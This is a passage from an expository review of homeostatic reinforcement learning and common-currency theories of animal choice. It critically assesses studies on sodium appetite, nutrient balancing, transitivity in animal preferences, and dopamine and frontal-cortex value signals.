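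To keep an animal healthy, the estimate has to be right on average, so experience should correct it. There is some evidence that this happens. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that animals work harder over time for sugar but not for a sweet taste without calories, even though they still prefer that taste. Other evidence suggests that correction can be very slow. In *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, Anthony Sclafani recalls rats that always had food available and drank a flavoured solution while a pump put carbohydrate into their stomachs. They came to choose that flavour 96% of the time. The preference then lasted through 4 to 40 days of tests without the carbohydrate, when an estimate that tracks nutrition should have been falling.

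Modellers also have to decide what to attach the estimate to. The sodium model described below attaches it to a taste, so water delivered through a tube, which the animal doesn't taste, gets no estimate. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, attach it to an action instead. Under their equation, a bird would learn that pecking the yellow key relieves thirst, and would come to peck it even when the water went straight to its stomach. McFarland's birds did not, which favours attaching the estimate to taste, at least for water.

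### Sodium appetite and dopamine

Rats normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly after a drug has depleted their sodium. Lithium chloride tastes like ordinary salt (sodium chloride), and sodium-depleted rats at first drink both equally. They drink little potassium chloride, which tastes different. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) models this behaviour with sodium as the only need. Every 15 seconds, a simulated rat chooses one of two bottles or neither. After each drink, it moves its estimate of how much sodium that taste provides toward the amount it received.

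The researchers then compared the model's reward prediction error with recordings of dopamine. This error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and many neuroscientists think that dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries it. The researchers had fitted the model to only one number, the share of potassium solution that rats drank in a ten-minute test, which the table separates from the other results.

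| Result | How the model arrives at it |
|---|---|
| Potassium solution makes up about a tenth of what rats drink | Fitted |
| Rats drink sodium and lithium about equally | Assumed, since both tastes start with the same estimate |
| Dopamine rises for sodium and lithium but not for potassium | Not fitted, but follows largely from the same assumption about taste |
| The dopamine response to sodium shrinks over ten doses | Not fitted |
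| Rats with enough sodium show no dopamine response to it | Not fitted; follows from having a setpoint |
| Rats offered only lithium learn to stop drinking it | Predicted, with no experiment yet |

The simulation used six adjustable quantities, including the setpoint and the effort of drinking, to match that one number, so the fit is weak evidence. The shrinking response is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the published simulations, the sodium setpoint is about 212 units, a depleted rat starts at 2, and each dose adds about 0.38. Ten doses therefore make up less than 2% of the shortage, and the simulated rat still needs almost as much sodium as it did at the start. Nearly all the decline must come from the rat learning to expect the salt, which would also happen in a model that didn't represent the body.

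The fact that rats with enough sodium did not respond is more informative, because a model that ignores the body's state would predict the same response in every rat. Duriez and colleagues scaled the largest response to 1 in both the model and the data, so they tested only the relative sizes of the responses. The comparisons for individual doses involve only five or six rats, and finding no significant difference between the model and the data in so small a sample is weak support for the model.

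The lithium prediction is specific enough for an experiment to disprove. With only lithium available, the simulated rats drink at first, then nearly stop once they learn that it doesn't restore their sodium. Real rats might stop for another reason, which an experiment would have to rule out: lithium chloride makes them ill, and rats readily learn to avoid tastes that came before an illness. The model also predicts that rats with both sodium and lithium will value the salty taste at about half its true worth, because half of their drinks contain no sodium, and will drink more in total before they are satisfied.

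### Acting before a need arises

Hull's theory did not easily explain why animals disturb a body already in balance. One example involves alcohol, which lowers a rat's temperature. In an experiment published in 1980, James Mansfield and Christopher Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol and took their temperature four times over the next two hours. The rats' temperature fell clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days.

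On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The cue had come to trigger a warming response. Getting used to alcohol would not by itself explain this rise. After four days of the cue alone, the response had weakened, and alcohol's cooling effect was stronger again at the next injection.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that can respond to the cue by warming itself or doing nothing. Alcohol follows an hour later either way. Over repeated trials the agent learns to warm itself, for the same reason that a simulated animal learns to shiver before the cold. When the alcohol is withheld, the agent overheats, as the rats did. The modellers built in the warming response and its timing, so the simulation shows that a drive-reduction reward can train an animal to use such a response, but not where the response comes from.

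The theory also predicts that rats could learn a new action for the same purpose, such as pressing a lever for heat when a signal warns of cold. Keramati and Gutkin say this prediction distinguishes the theory from allostasis, the theory that the body regulates itself by predicting its needs. As they describe allostasis, a predicted need moves the setpoint, and the body then reacts to its distance from the new setpoint, with no role for reward.

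Allostasis combines two claims, that animals anticipate their needs and that their setpoints change, and only the second may need a separate theory. Homeostatic reinforcement learning already accounts for anticipation with a fixed setpoint. Yoshida and colleagues extend this account to fever, in which a higher temperature helps to clear an infection, so tolerating one deviation shortens another. But an animal with its first fever has had no chance to learn this, so the response must have evolved. Physiologists usually describe fever as a raised setpoint, because a feverish animal seeks warmth even when its temperature is already above normal.

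An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts in the case of alcohol. After the usual cue, experimenters could give the rats a second signal that no alcohol is coming that day. If a rat had warmed itself only to prepare for the alcohol, it should now try to cool down. If its setpoint had risen, it should keep defending the higher temperature until the setpoint fell back.

Lasting changes are harder to explain with a fixed setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin suggested that a setpoint that shifts with experience might explain drug tolerance and obesity, and a later model of cocaine addiction included such shifts. This weakens the guarantee that maximizing reward keeps the body healthy, because an agent that can move its setpoint through its behaviour can reduce its drive by shifting the setpoint toward its body's unhealthy state. A theory with movable setpoints therefore needs a rule for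 what moves them, which the original model lacks.

### Two nutrients and one compromise

The experiments described so far each involved one need. In the 1990s, the biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer studied two together by giving young locusts artificial foods with known amounts of protein and carbohydrate. Locusts with a choice of two foods adjusted how much of each they ate, and reached roughly the same total of each nutrient even when the experimenters changed the pair of foods. If the locusts had regulated only calories, their mix of nutrients would have varied with the foods. They must therefore regulate protein and carbohydrate separately. Simpson and Raubenheimer call the pair of totals the intake target.

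A locust given only one unbalanced food cannot reach the target. It has to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or both. Simpson and Raubenheimer call the pattern of where animals stop eating a *rule of compromise*.

If the drive formula is right, this rule reveals its exponent n. Suppose the target is 10 units of each nutrient and the only food has 2 units of protein for every unit of carbohydrate. The animal should stop eating where its drive is lowest:

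| Exponent n | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten | Protein surplus | Carbohydrate shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| very large | 13.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The root m makes no difference here, as in the choice between food and water. With n = 2, the animal should stop eating at the point closest to its target in a straight line. Migratory locusts, which eat mainly grasses, come close to this. Desert locusts, which have a broader diet, eat more of the surplus nutrient, until the surplus roughly equals the shortfall. The formula matches them only if n is far above the 4 that modellers commonly use.

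People seem to follow a different rule. Simpson and Raubenheimer argue that people keep their protein intake fairly steady, so they overeat carbohydrate and fat when their food is low in protein. Whatever the value of n, the formula can reproduce this pattern only if it gives protein more weight than carbohydrate and fat, which amounts to measuring protein in smaller units.

These experiments rule out a reward based on calories alone, but they are consistent with a single reward that has a term for each nutrient. A rule of compromise implies a rate at which the animal trades a surplus of one nutrient against a shortage of the other. But the locust may never calculate a combined drive. Simpson's group had found that a locust's taste receptors respond less to amino acids, the building blocks of protein, when its blood contains plenty of them, and less to sugar when its blood is rich in sugar.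 These two separate adjustments might be enough to produce the compromise, in which case the drive formula would describe the locust's behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it.

### When animals seek hunger

Berridge proposes, as an alternative to drive theories, that hunger acts mainly by making food more attractive. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, food is also worth more to a hungry animal, but hunger itself is a punishment that a later feast does not make up for, which is where the model differs from Berridge's view.

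Researchers can now test this directly by switching on neurons that make a mouse eat, which lie in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. In one study that Berridge cites, mice later avoided a flavour they had tasted while these neurons were on, as if hunger had been unpleasant, but in another, mice worked to switch the neurons on. If the neurons' activity is the drive, the second result contradicts the model. A defender of the model could reply that the stimulation also reached reward circuits, as the electrodes of the 1960s may have, but would need to measure those circuits to show it. For thirst, the evidence Berridge describes favours the drive account, since mice worked to turn off the neurons that made them drink. He suspects that gentler stimulation might reverse this result.

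Learned cues are another difficulty for the model. A rat does not eat more in a place where it has often been hungry, which the model can explain because being there does not change the state of the body. But a signal that used to come with food can make a rat eat even when it is full. This is harder to explain, since in the model eating past the setpoint should be punishing. Berridge's theory explains it more easily, and also explains why sodium-starved rats are suddenly attracted to a salt cue they had previously avoided.

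### Motives without an obvious setpoint

Some motives have no obvious connection to a bodily shortage. In 1950, Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that monkeys repeatedly took apart a mechanical puzzle without any food reward. A few years later, Robert Butler found that monkeys in a closed box learned a task just to open a window and look out. Young animals also play when they are fed, warm and safe. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and they call social and novelty rewards a "key challenge".

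Yoshida and colleagues reply that setpoints may extend beyond the body. They cite a proposal that people set financial goals that work like setpoints, and recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus regulate how much social contact an animal has. Extending the idea this way risks letting researchers invent a setpoint for anything an animal does. For example, a researcher could claim that a monkey opens a window because its "view level" is low and stops because the level has been restored.

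A proposed setpoint does more than rename a behaviour if it makes predictions that could fail. An animal should want something more after going without it, want it less when it is freely available, and find too much of it unpleasant. Evidence on social contact and play supports the first prediction. Jaak Panksepp and others found that young rats kept alone play more once they are back together, much as a hungry rat eats more.

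Money does badly on the third, since few people who pass a savings goal would pay to get rid of the excess. A modeller could make the drive one-sided, so that a surplus does no harm, but the model would then no longer predict that a surplus is unwelcome. Curiosity fits worst, because an explored place does not become new again the way a full stomach becomes empty. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a reward for unexplored situations alongside the homeostatic one. That is sensible for building agents, but it gives up the claim that all reward comes from meeting needs.

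Even a model of hunger alone can be too flexible. Uchida and colleagues add a number η (eta) that makes the simulated animal feel its shortages more or less strongly than it should. Setting η below 1 produces the reduced appetite that some people with depression have, and setting it above 1 reproduces features of the increased appetite that others have. But with one need, η multiplies every reward by the same constant. If the learner's value estimates all start at zero, as they do in this model, changing η has the same effect on behaviour as making choices more or less random. Researchers therefore cannot use eating records alone to distinguish a weak sense of hunger from more random choices. They would also need an independent measurement of how strongly the animal senses its own state.

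The model is easier to test when a researcher measures the setpoint first and then changes something else. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an animal that gets 1 gram of food per lever press until the dose drops without warning to 0.125 grams. An animal that acts only when it falls below some minimum should switch straight from a slow steady rate to a faster one. An animal that learns to stay close to its setpoint should wait its usual time, press once, still be hungry, and press several times in quick succession before settling into the new rate. Frustration at a smaller reward could also cause a burst of pressing, so the length of the burst matters. Under the model, it should end after about eight presses, when the animal has made up the missing gram.

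## How to test whether an animal's choices follow one ranking

In their lever-pressing test, Keramati and Gutkin assume that the reward is hunger relief and predict what an animal will do to get it. A more general test is to check whether the animal's choices fit any single ranking of its options, without assuming what the reward is. If they don't, the animal can't be maximizing a score attached to each option, whether that score represents relief, energy or pleasure.

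### Three conditions on choice

An animal that follows one ranking meets three conditions, as long as its own state and the foods themselves stay the same:

- **Completeness.** The animal can compare any two foods. Given acorns and hazelnuts, a squirrel prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** A squirrel that prefers acorns to hazelnuts and hazelnuts to beechnuts also prefers acorns to beechnuts.
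- **Independence from irrelevant options.** A squirrel that prefers acorns to hazelnuts still does so when there are stale beechnuts next to them.

If the first two conditions hold, a researcher can score each food by how many of the others the squirrel chooses it over. Acorns get 2, hazelnuts 1 and beechnuts 0, and the squirrel always takes the food with the highest score. The third condition means that the same scores work whichever foods are available. The scores show only the order of preference, so 50, 7 and 3 would work just as well. To measure how much more the squirrel prefers acorns, a researcher needs a further condition about gambles.

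Completeness is hard to test, because a hungry squirrel will take something even if it cannot compare two foods. It might choose each food half the time, just as it would if it valued them equally. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can make one portion slightly larger. A squirrel that valued the foods equally should start to favour the larger portion, while one that cannot compare them should keep choosing at random.

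Animals rarely make the same choice every time, so researchers compare how often they choose each option. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a strict and a weak version of the third condition for such percentages. Suppose a squirrel takes acorns 60% of the time and hazelnuts 40%, and then beechnuts are added, which it takes 20% of the time. Under the strict version, called the constant-ratio rule, acorns and hazelnuts keep their ratio of 3 to 2, so their shares fall to 48% and 32%. The weak version, called regularity, only requires that neither share rises.

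### The argument from one body

In 1975, McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that an animal's needs have to compete because they share one body. A squirrel that is both hungry and thirsty can't climb an oak and run to a pond at the same time, so it has to choose. It goes for food at some combinations of hunger and thirst, and for water at others. On the boundary between them, the two tendencies are equally strong, so a certain amount of hunger counts for as much as a certain amount of thirst, as if both were on one scale. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, cited this work for the claim that an animal needs a common currency to rank its needs, and proposed that the currency is pleasure.

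In 1986, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston used evolution to argue for a common currency. Eating and hiding both affect how many descendants an animal is likely to leave, so biologists can compare them in those terms. If a trip across the lawn adds 0.3 expected young through food and subtracts 0.2 through the risk of hawks, natural selection favours squirrels that make the trip. According to Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, McNamara and Houston also observed that biologists had mostly succeeded with narrower currencies, such as the rate of energy gain.

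Neither argument proves that the animal's brain contains such a scale. The 1986 argument concerns only which actions selection favours. An animal has only one body, so something must settle each contest, but a squirrel with circular preferences would also do only one thing at a time. Researchers therefore have to observe whether an animal's choices are consistent. If they are, one scale describes them, but the animal's brain may not use one to choose.

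Spurrett illustrates the gap with a sea slug that eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other slugs, but doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them. During laying, the slug releases a hormone that inhibits the movement of its mouth. An observer could rank the slug's own eggs below all its other foods, even though nothing inside the slug gives them a low value.

A more modest argument for a real internal scale is that it would be useful. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, compares such a scale with a fixed hierarchy, in which one need always takes priority over another. A squirrel that always put safety above food would give up even a large meal for the slightest drop in danger. It would miss gains available to a squirrel that could weigh food against safety.

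This squirrel's choices would still meet all three conditions. But if safety and food vary continuously, no scale that gives each option a single number can represent those choices. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to rank the meals at that level, and there are too many levels for the stretches to fit without overlapping. A test of whether choices follow one quantity therefore also has to check that the animal makes trade-offs.

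### Monkeys that trade one juice for another

*Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017) reports such a test on two rhesus monkeys over several months. On each trial, a monkey touched a screen to choose between two bundles, each containing set amounts of two drinks, such as blackcurrant and grape juice. The researchers kept one bundle fixed and varied the other until the monkey chose each half the time. They measured 921 of these indifference points and drew curves through bundles that a monkey valued equally.

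The curves show that, in one set of bundles, a monkey would trade roughly 0.2 ml of blackcurrant for an extra 0.1 ml of grape juice, so it valued grape about twice as highly. If it had cared about only one of the drinks, the curves would have been flat or vertical. Curves for better and worse bundles also never crossed. With one ranking they can't, because a bundle at the crossing would have to be as good as both the better bundles and the worse ones.

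The monkeys violated transitivity in 0 to 13% of trials on average, depending on the bundles. They usually did so no more often than they reversed the simple preferences on which the tests relied, which suggests that they had one ranking and made occasional mistakes.

Adding a third bundle did not change the ranking either. The researchers found 33 points at which a monkey chose each of three bundles equally often, and these points lay on average within 0.04 ml of the curves from two-way choices. When one bundle had 0.1 ml more of each drink than at such a point, the monkeys chose it 52% of the time, up from a third. Indifferent animals should respond this way to a small improvement, so the result is also evidence for completeness.

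Pastor-Bernier and colleagues conclude only that the monkeys behaved "as if" they maximized utility. The monkeys chose only among drinks, and one that consistently trades blackcurrant for grape might not trade food for safety in the same way. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover tested less similar rewards by having rats choose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values, as expected if they measured both on one scale.

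Consistent choice does not require a complicated brain. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a worm with about 300 neurons also chooses as if it were maximizing utility. A December 2025 review, *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, describes behaviour resembling decisions in pea plants and single-celled organisms, which have no neurons. Because an animal as simple as the worm can pass these tests, a pass is weaker evidence of how a brain compares its options.

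### Choices that run in a circle

In 1994, Sharoni Shafir reported that some honeybees made intransitive choices among artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. A simple rule can produce intransitive choices. Suppose a bee picks the flower with more nectar unless the other is at least 2 mm shallower, in which case it picks the shallower one. If three flowers are 4, 5 and 6 mm deep and hold 1, 2 and 3 drops of nectar, respectively, the bee prefers the 5 mm flower to the 4 mm one and the 6 mm flower to the 5 mm one, but the 4 mm flower to the 6 mm one.

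The bees may simply have been fuller when they made their later choices. An experimenter can check this by presenting the pairs in random order, so that no pair always comes when the bees are full.

In 2001, Thomas Waite reported intransitive choices in food-storing gray jays. The jays preferred one raisin a short way into a tube over two raisins further in, and the two over three raisins further still, but they did not prefer the one over the three.

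Waite also tested whether earlier choices affect later ones. One group of jays first chose 25 times between one raisin and three, while the other group chose 25 times between two single raisins. All of these raisins were half a metre inside tubes. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres into a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres in, where a jay should feel less safe. The jays that had previously seen only single raisins were more willing to go in for the three.

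Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that these jays had collected only about 25 raisins each by then, compared with about 62 in the other group. With less food stored, they had more to gain from taking a risk. This explanation is reasonable, but testing it would require giving both groups the same number of raisins first.

In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a giant single cell, had transitive preferences between pairs of foods, but that its preference between two foods changed when they added a third. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* attributes such shifts to positive feedback. The more of the cell moves toward a food, the more strongly it draws the rest, and a strength of attraction that works well for two options can work badly for three. This explains why the preference changed, but the slime mould still has no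 fixed ranking of the foods.

Percentages from a group can run in a circle even when every animal in it is consistent. Suppose one squirrel ranks acorns first, then hazelnuts, then beechnuts. Another ranks hazelnuts first, then beechnuts, then acorns, and a third ranks beechnuts first, then acorns, then hazelnuts. Two of the three prefer acorns to hazelnuts, two prefer hazelnuts to beechnuts, and two prefer beechnuts to acorns. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a circle in worms choosing among three odours, rules out a mix of consistent worms with different rankings as the explanation, and traces the circle to the way odours interact within single sensory neurons. A defender of one ranking could argue that an odour therefore smells different depending on what accompanies it, so the worms never compared the same three options.

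### Circles that maximize fitness

In 2007, Houston, McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal can violate transitivity while maximizing its fitness, because an option that remains available can protect the animal against bad luck later. Suppose a squirrel's morning meal affects how many young it can expect to raise. Pine cones are worth 5 young and acorns 4. A bird feeder across the lawn is full half the time, and is worth 6 when full and 0 when empty. By the time the squirrel gets back from the feeder, rivals will have taken the acorns but not the pine cones.

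| Options | Expected young | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pine cones or acorns | 5 or 4 | Pine cones |
| Acorns or feeder | 4 or 3 | Acorns |
| Feeder or pine cones | 5.5 or 5 | Feeder |

The feeder is worth only 3 on average when the alternative is acorns. When the alternative is pine cones, the squirrel can return to them if the feeder is empty, so the trip is worth (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5. Its choices form a circle even though it maximizes the same quantity every time. The circle disappears if the observer counts "the feeder, with pine cones to fall back on" as a separate option from the feeder alone.

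### When a change of state is a finding

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested the changed-state explanation on European starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter wait. Both options gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. In some experiments, the birds also trained with one of two decoys, which gave only a quarter of a unit per second. One was a large meal with an even longer wait, and the other was an even smaller meal with a short wait.

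The two decoys were equally poor by this measure, but birds that trained with the large-meal decoy ate more. This happened because a minute passed between feeding opportunities, so the size of a meal affected a bird's total intake much more than the wait did.

| Experiment | Preference for the larger, later meal |
|---|---|
| No decoys, but extra food to copy the difference in intake | Stronger when the birds had eaten less |
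| Decoys, with the difference in intake left alone | Tended to be stronger when the birds had eaten less (p = 0.06) |
| Decoys, with extra food to even out intake | No detectable difference |

The researchers also compared choices with and without the decoy present after the same training, and again found no detectable difference. The decoy groups had only six birds each, so they could have missed a small effect of the decoy itself. The experiment without decoys is the most convincing because a difference in food alone changed the birds' preferences.

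Explaining a result by a change in the animal's state is an excuse if the researcher proposes the change after seeing the result and could have used it to explain the opposite result too. Hunger could easily be misused this way, because the starlings were more willing to wait for a large meal when they had eaten less, while other experiments have found that hunger makes animals more impulsive. Schuck-Paim and colleagues avoided the problem by using the experiment without decoys to predict which way the preference should move in the others. They also ran the controls that such an explanation needs, reproducing the shift by changing only the birds' food and removing it by making intake equal.

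Schuck-Paim and colleagues also use changes of state to explain an earlier hummingbird experiment, but that experiment lacked these controls. The hummingbirds' preference for one artificial flower over another grew stronger when the experimenters added a poorer one as a decoy. The preferred flower gave 92.0 joules per second, the other 81.9 and the decoy 59.5. If the birds made a fifth of their choices to the decoy and split the rest evenly, their average rate of energy intake would fall by about 6%. Only an experiment that lowers intake by this amount without a decoy could show whether that is enough to change their choices. Schuck-Paim and colleagues say that more analysis is needed, and do not claim that changes of state explain every violation.

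Hunger can also affect how consistent an animal's choices are, even if its ranking stays the same. Suppose a monkey's drive is its hunger squared, and it mistakenly takes 1 unit of food when it could have had 2. It loses 9 units of reward if its hunger is 6, but only 1 if its hunger is 2. A well-fed monkey therefore has less reason to choose carefully. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a monkey called Ada made several circular sets of choices when she was full. But she chose between each pair of foods only twice, so a few careless choices could have produced them.

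### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied how mice that were both hungry and thirsty divided their choices between food and water. They held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts that were equally easy to reach, one for liquid food and one for water. An odour signalled that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got. Each of the 15 mice made hundreds of choices before it was full.

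The mice chose the same reward repeatedly, then suddenly switched. When their hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of these runs fit a constant chance of switching of about 6% at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices.

A mouse chose water more often when it was relatively thirsty, but its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. One weakness of this comparison is that the researchers measured thirst by how much water the mouse went on to drink before it stopped. They avoided this problem in another experiment by activating thirst neurons for 10 seconds at a time in two hungry mice. The mice sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes kept eating. When they switched, they tended to keep drinking for at least 10 seconds after the stimulation ended.

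The simplest homeostatic model with a single reward makes the wrong prediction. If the drive is hunger squared plus thirst squared, a unit of food brings a reward of 2 × hunger − 1, and a unit of water brings 2 × thirst − 1, so the mouse should always choose whichever it needs more. With a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 6, it should eat four times and then alternate between food and water.

Adding a penalty for switching would make the mouse stay longer at each spout. Suppose each switch carries a penalty of 16 and the mouse looks only one choice ahead. It will eat until its hunger is 8 units below its thirst, then drink until its thirst is 8 units below its hunger, so each run will last about 16 choices. The average run length now matches, but the runs are too regular. With a constant 6% chance of switching, more than a quarter of runs end within five choices and more than a quarter last beyond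 20. The penalty is also hard to justify when both spouts are within reach, although mice may have evolved to stay with one need because food and water are usually further apart in the wild.

How a hungry and thirsty mouse should behave depends on how its drives compete. If the drives formed a fixed hierarchy, the mouse would satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, but the mice did not do this. If the drive in control tends to stay in control, and random brain activity occasionally switches control to the other, the mouse should choose the same reward in runs of irregular length, with sudden switches between food and water. Richman and colleagues propose a similar model, in which the state of the brain is like a ball jittering around a landscape with one hollow for food and another for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow, thirst deepens the water hollow, and the mouse's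 choice depends on where the ball is when the odour arrives.

A defender of one ranking can add randomness and the mouse's last choice to the model. The ranking would then put food above water after the mouse has eaten, and water above food after it has drunk, even if its needs are the same in both cases. That would describe the runs, but it gives up much of the original idea that the animal compares its current needs.

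Waiting time can help distinguish these accounts. If randomness enters only when the mouse chooses, a longer wait should not make a switch more likely as long as the mouse's needs stay the same. In the landscape model, a longer wait should make a switch more likely because the ball has more time to wander into the other hollow. The mice did switch more often after longer waits, although the model accounted for only about 40% of the variation with waiting time. Brain activity in the second before the odour also predicted which reward a mouse would choose, so the mouse had usually settled on food or water before it knew that either was available.

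## How to look for one value signal or several in the brain

Richman and colleagues could predict a mouse's next choice from its brain activity, but this does not show whether the brain compares food and water on one scale. To find out, researchers look for neurons whose activity follows the value of a reward, whatever the reward is. Much of this work concerns dopamine neurons, because they seem to send a single number across the brain.

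### Dopamine as a prediction error

The reward prediction error, which Duriez and colleagues compared with dopamine recordings, also counts changes in expected future reward. If V is the agent's estimate of a state's value, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, the error is

δ = r + γV(new state) − V(old state)

A positive error makes the agent raise its estimate for the old state, and a negative error makes it lower the estimate.

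Suppose a light comes on at random moments, and one step later a monkey gets juice with a reward of 10. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the errors are:

| Event | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | 10 |
| The juice arrives | 10 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | −10 |

Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern closely. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017) review the recordings in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*. The neurons usually fire between 0.3 and 8 times a second, but unexpected juice sets off a burst at 20 to 30 times a second. Once a monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the burst follows the light instead. If the juice then doesn't come, the neurons can fall silent for up to half a second.

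Dopamine neurons also match the algorithm in cases where it learns nothing. If a light already predicts the juice and an experimenter adds a sound, the juice is no surprise, so the error is zero and the sound gains no value. Dopamine neurons don't start responding to the sound either. They also seem to cause learning, since a monkey came to prefer objects whose juice came with artificial stimulation of its dopamine neurons over objects that brought the same juice alone.

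A rhesus monkey has fewer than 200,000 dopamine neurons, but their branches reach the frontal cortex and all parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Because so few neurons reach so much of the brain, and most of them respond to juice in the same way, many researchers concluded that they all send the same number. Schultz writes in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015) that they "emit a global reward signal". The first of the three imaginary squirrels, whose whole brain learns from one total, would have dopamine neurons that work this way.

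### Why one error signal does not prove one reward

Vamplew and colleagues object that dopamine seems to signal the prediction error rather than the reward itself. Juice that a trained monkey expects still relieves its thirst but no longer sets off a burst of dopamine activity. An error of 2 can come from a reward of 12 when the monkey expected 10, or from a reward of 2 when it expected nothing, so nobody can work out the reward from the error alone. They add that one error signal can drive learning about many things, so an animal with one such signal could still have several objectives.

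A line of algebra supports them. If food and water have separate rewards and separate predictions, then

(r_food + r_water) − (V_food + V_water) = (r_food − V_food) + (r_water − V_water)

The brain could combine its needs into one reward and subtract one prediction, or it could calculate a separate error for each need and add the errors at the end. Dopamine neurons would fire in the same way in both cases. A defender of scalar reward can argue that any brain region trained by the dopamine signal learns to increase total reward either way.

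Evidence that the brain treats food and water differently can therefore mean three things:

- **Separate inputs.** Hunger and thirst affect a common signal by different routes. Any model with a single reward needs this, because the brain has to calculate the reward from something.
- **Separate teaching signals.** Food and water train different connections, so the brain does not learn from one number.
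- **Separate control of action.** Circuits for feeding, drinking or escape influence behaviour directly, without first putting their options on a common scale.

### Dopamine neurons that follow preferences

Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014, *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*) tested whether dopamine neurons respond to what a reward is worth to the animal or to its physical properties. Two monkeys chose among six cues that promised different juices, either a guaranteed 0.45 ml or an even chance of 0.3 or 0.6 ml. Their choices were transitive in all 20 sets of three cues. The researchers used indifference points to give each cue a value in millilitres of blackcurrant juice.

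The researchers recorded 77 dopamine neurons while the monkeys saw one cue at a time. Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant to the other juice, and in both the neurons responded more to it. Only one monkey liked the gambles, and only in that monkey did the neurons respond more to them. This difference is the strongest part of the evidence, because the gambles were the same for both monkeys. Cues of equal value produced equal responses even when they predicted different rewards. About two thirds of the individual neurons tracked value.

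In a further test on one monkey, 15 of 20 dopamine neurons followed the monkey's ranking of different amounts of juice and of a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut. *Reward Bases*, a later paper that models separate dopamine signals for different rewards, cautions that this result needs checking in more animals. The test also did not vary the monkey's hunger and thirst separately, and juice provides both sugar and water. It therefore shows that dopamine neurons can signal the value of two kinds of food on one scale, but not that they can do the same for two needs.

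The match also holds from trial to trial. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained monkeys to bid for juice under rules that gave them a reason to bid what the juice was worth to them. Their bids for the same amount of juice varied, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids.

Dopamine neurons follow subjective value, but that value does not quite fit the drive formula. Monkeys tend to seek risk when the amounts of juice are small and avoid it when they are large. Their value for juice therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off, an S-shaped curve that Schultz (2024) describes in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*. Dopamine responses to unexpected juice follow the same curve. With the exponents that modellers use, the drive formula makes each extra unit worth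 less than the one before, so it gives the upper part of the S but not the lower part.

A complete common scale would also have to subtract unpleasant things, such as bitter tastes and effort. Bitter substances do reduce dopamine responses. But in one experiment that Alikaya and colleagues describe, making a reward harder to get reduced the responses of only some dopamine neurons. They note that the experimenters measured effort by reaction times and errors, which may not reflect how hard the monkey found the work.

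### Value in the frontal cortex

The brain needs an estimate of value before it can calculate an error in that estimate. Many researchers look for one in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, and others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their responses did not depend on which side each juice appeared on or how the monkey had to move. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory also describes a third group of neurons, which respond to the type of juice chosen.

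Brain imaging suggests something similar in people. In 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people while they made real purchasing decisions about food, other goods and gambles. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower middle surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the value of all three. In *The root of all value* (2012), Levy and Glimcher combined results from many imaging studies and identified part of this region as the main area that represents value on a common scale.

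However, imaging cannot show that the same neurons respond to food and money. It measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons. One group of neurons in a block could respond to food and another to money, and their combined signal would still look like a common scale.

### The case against value signals

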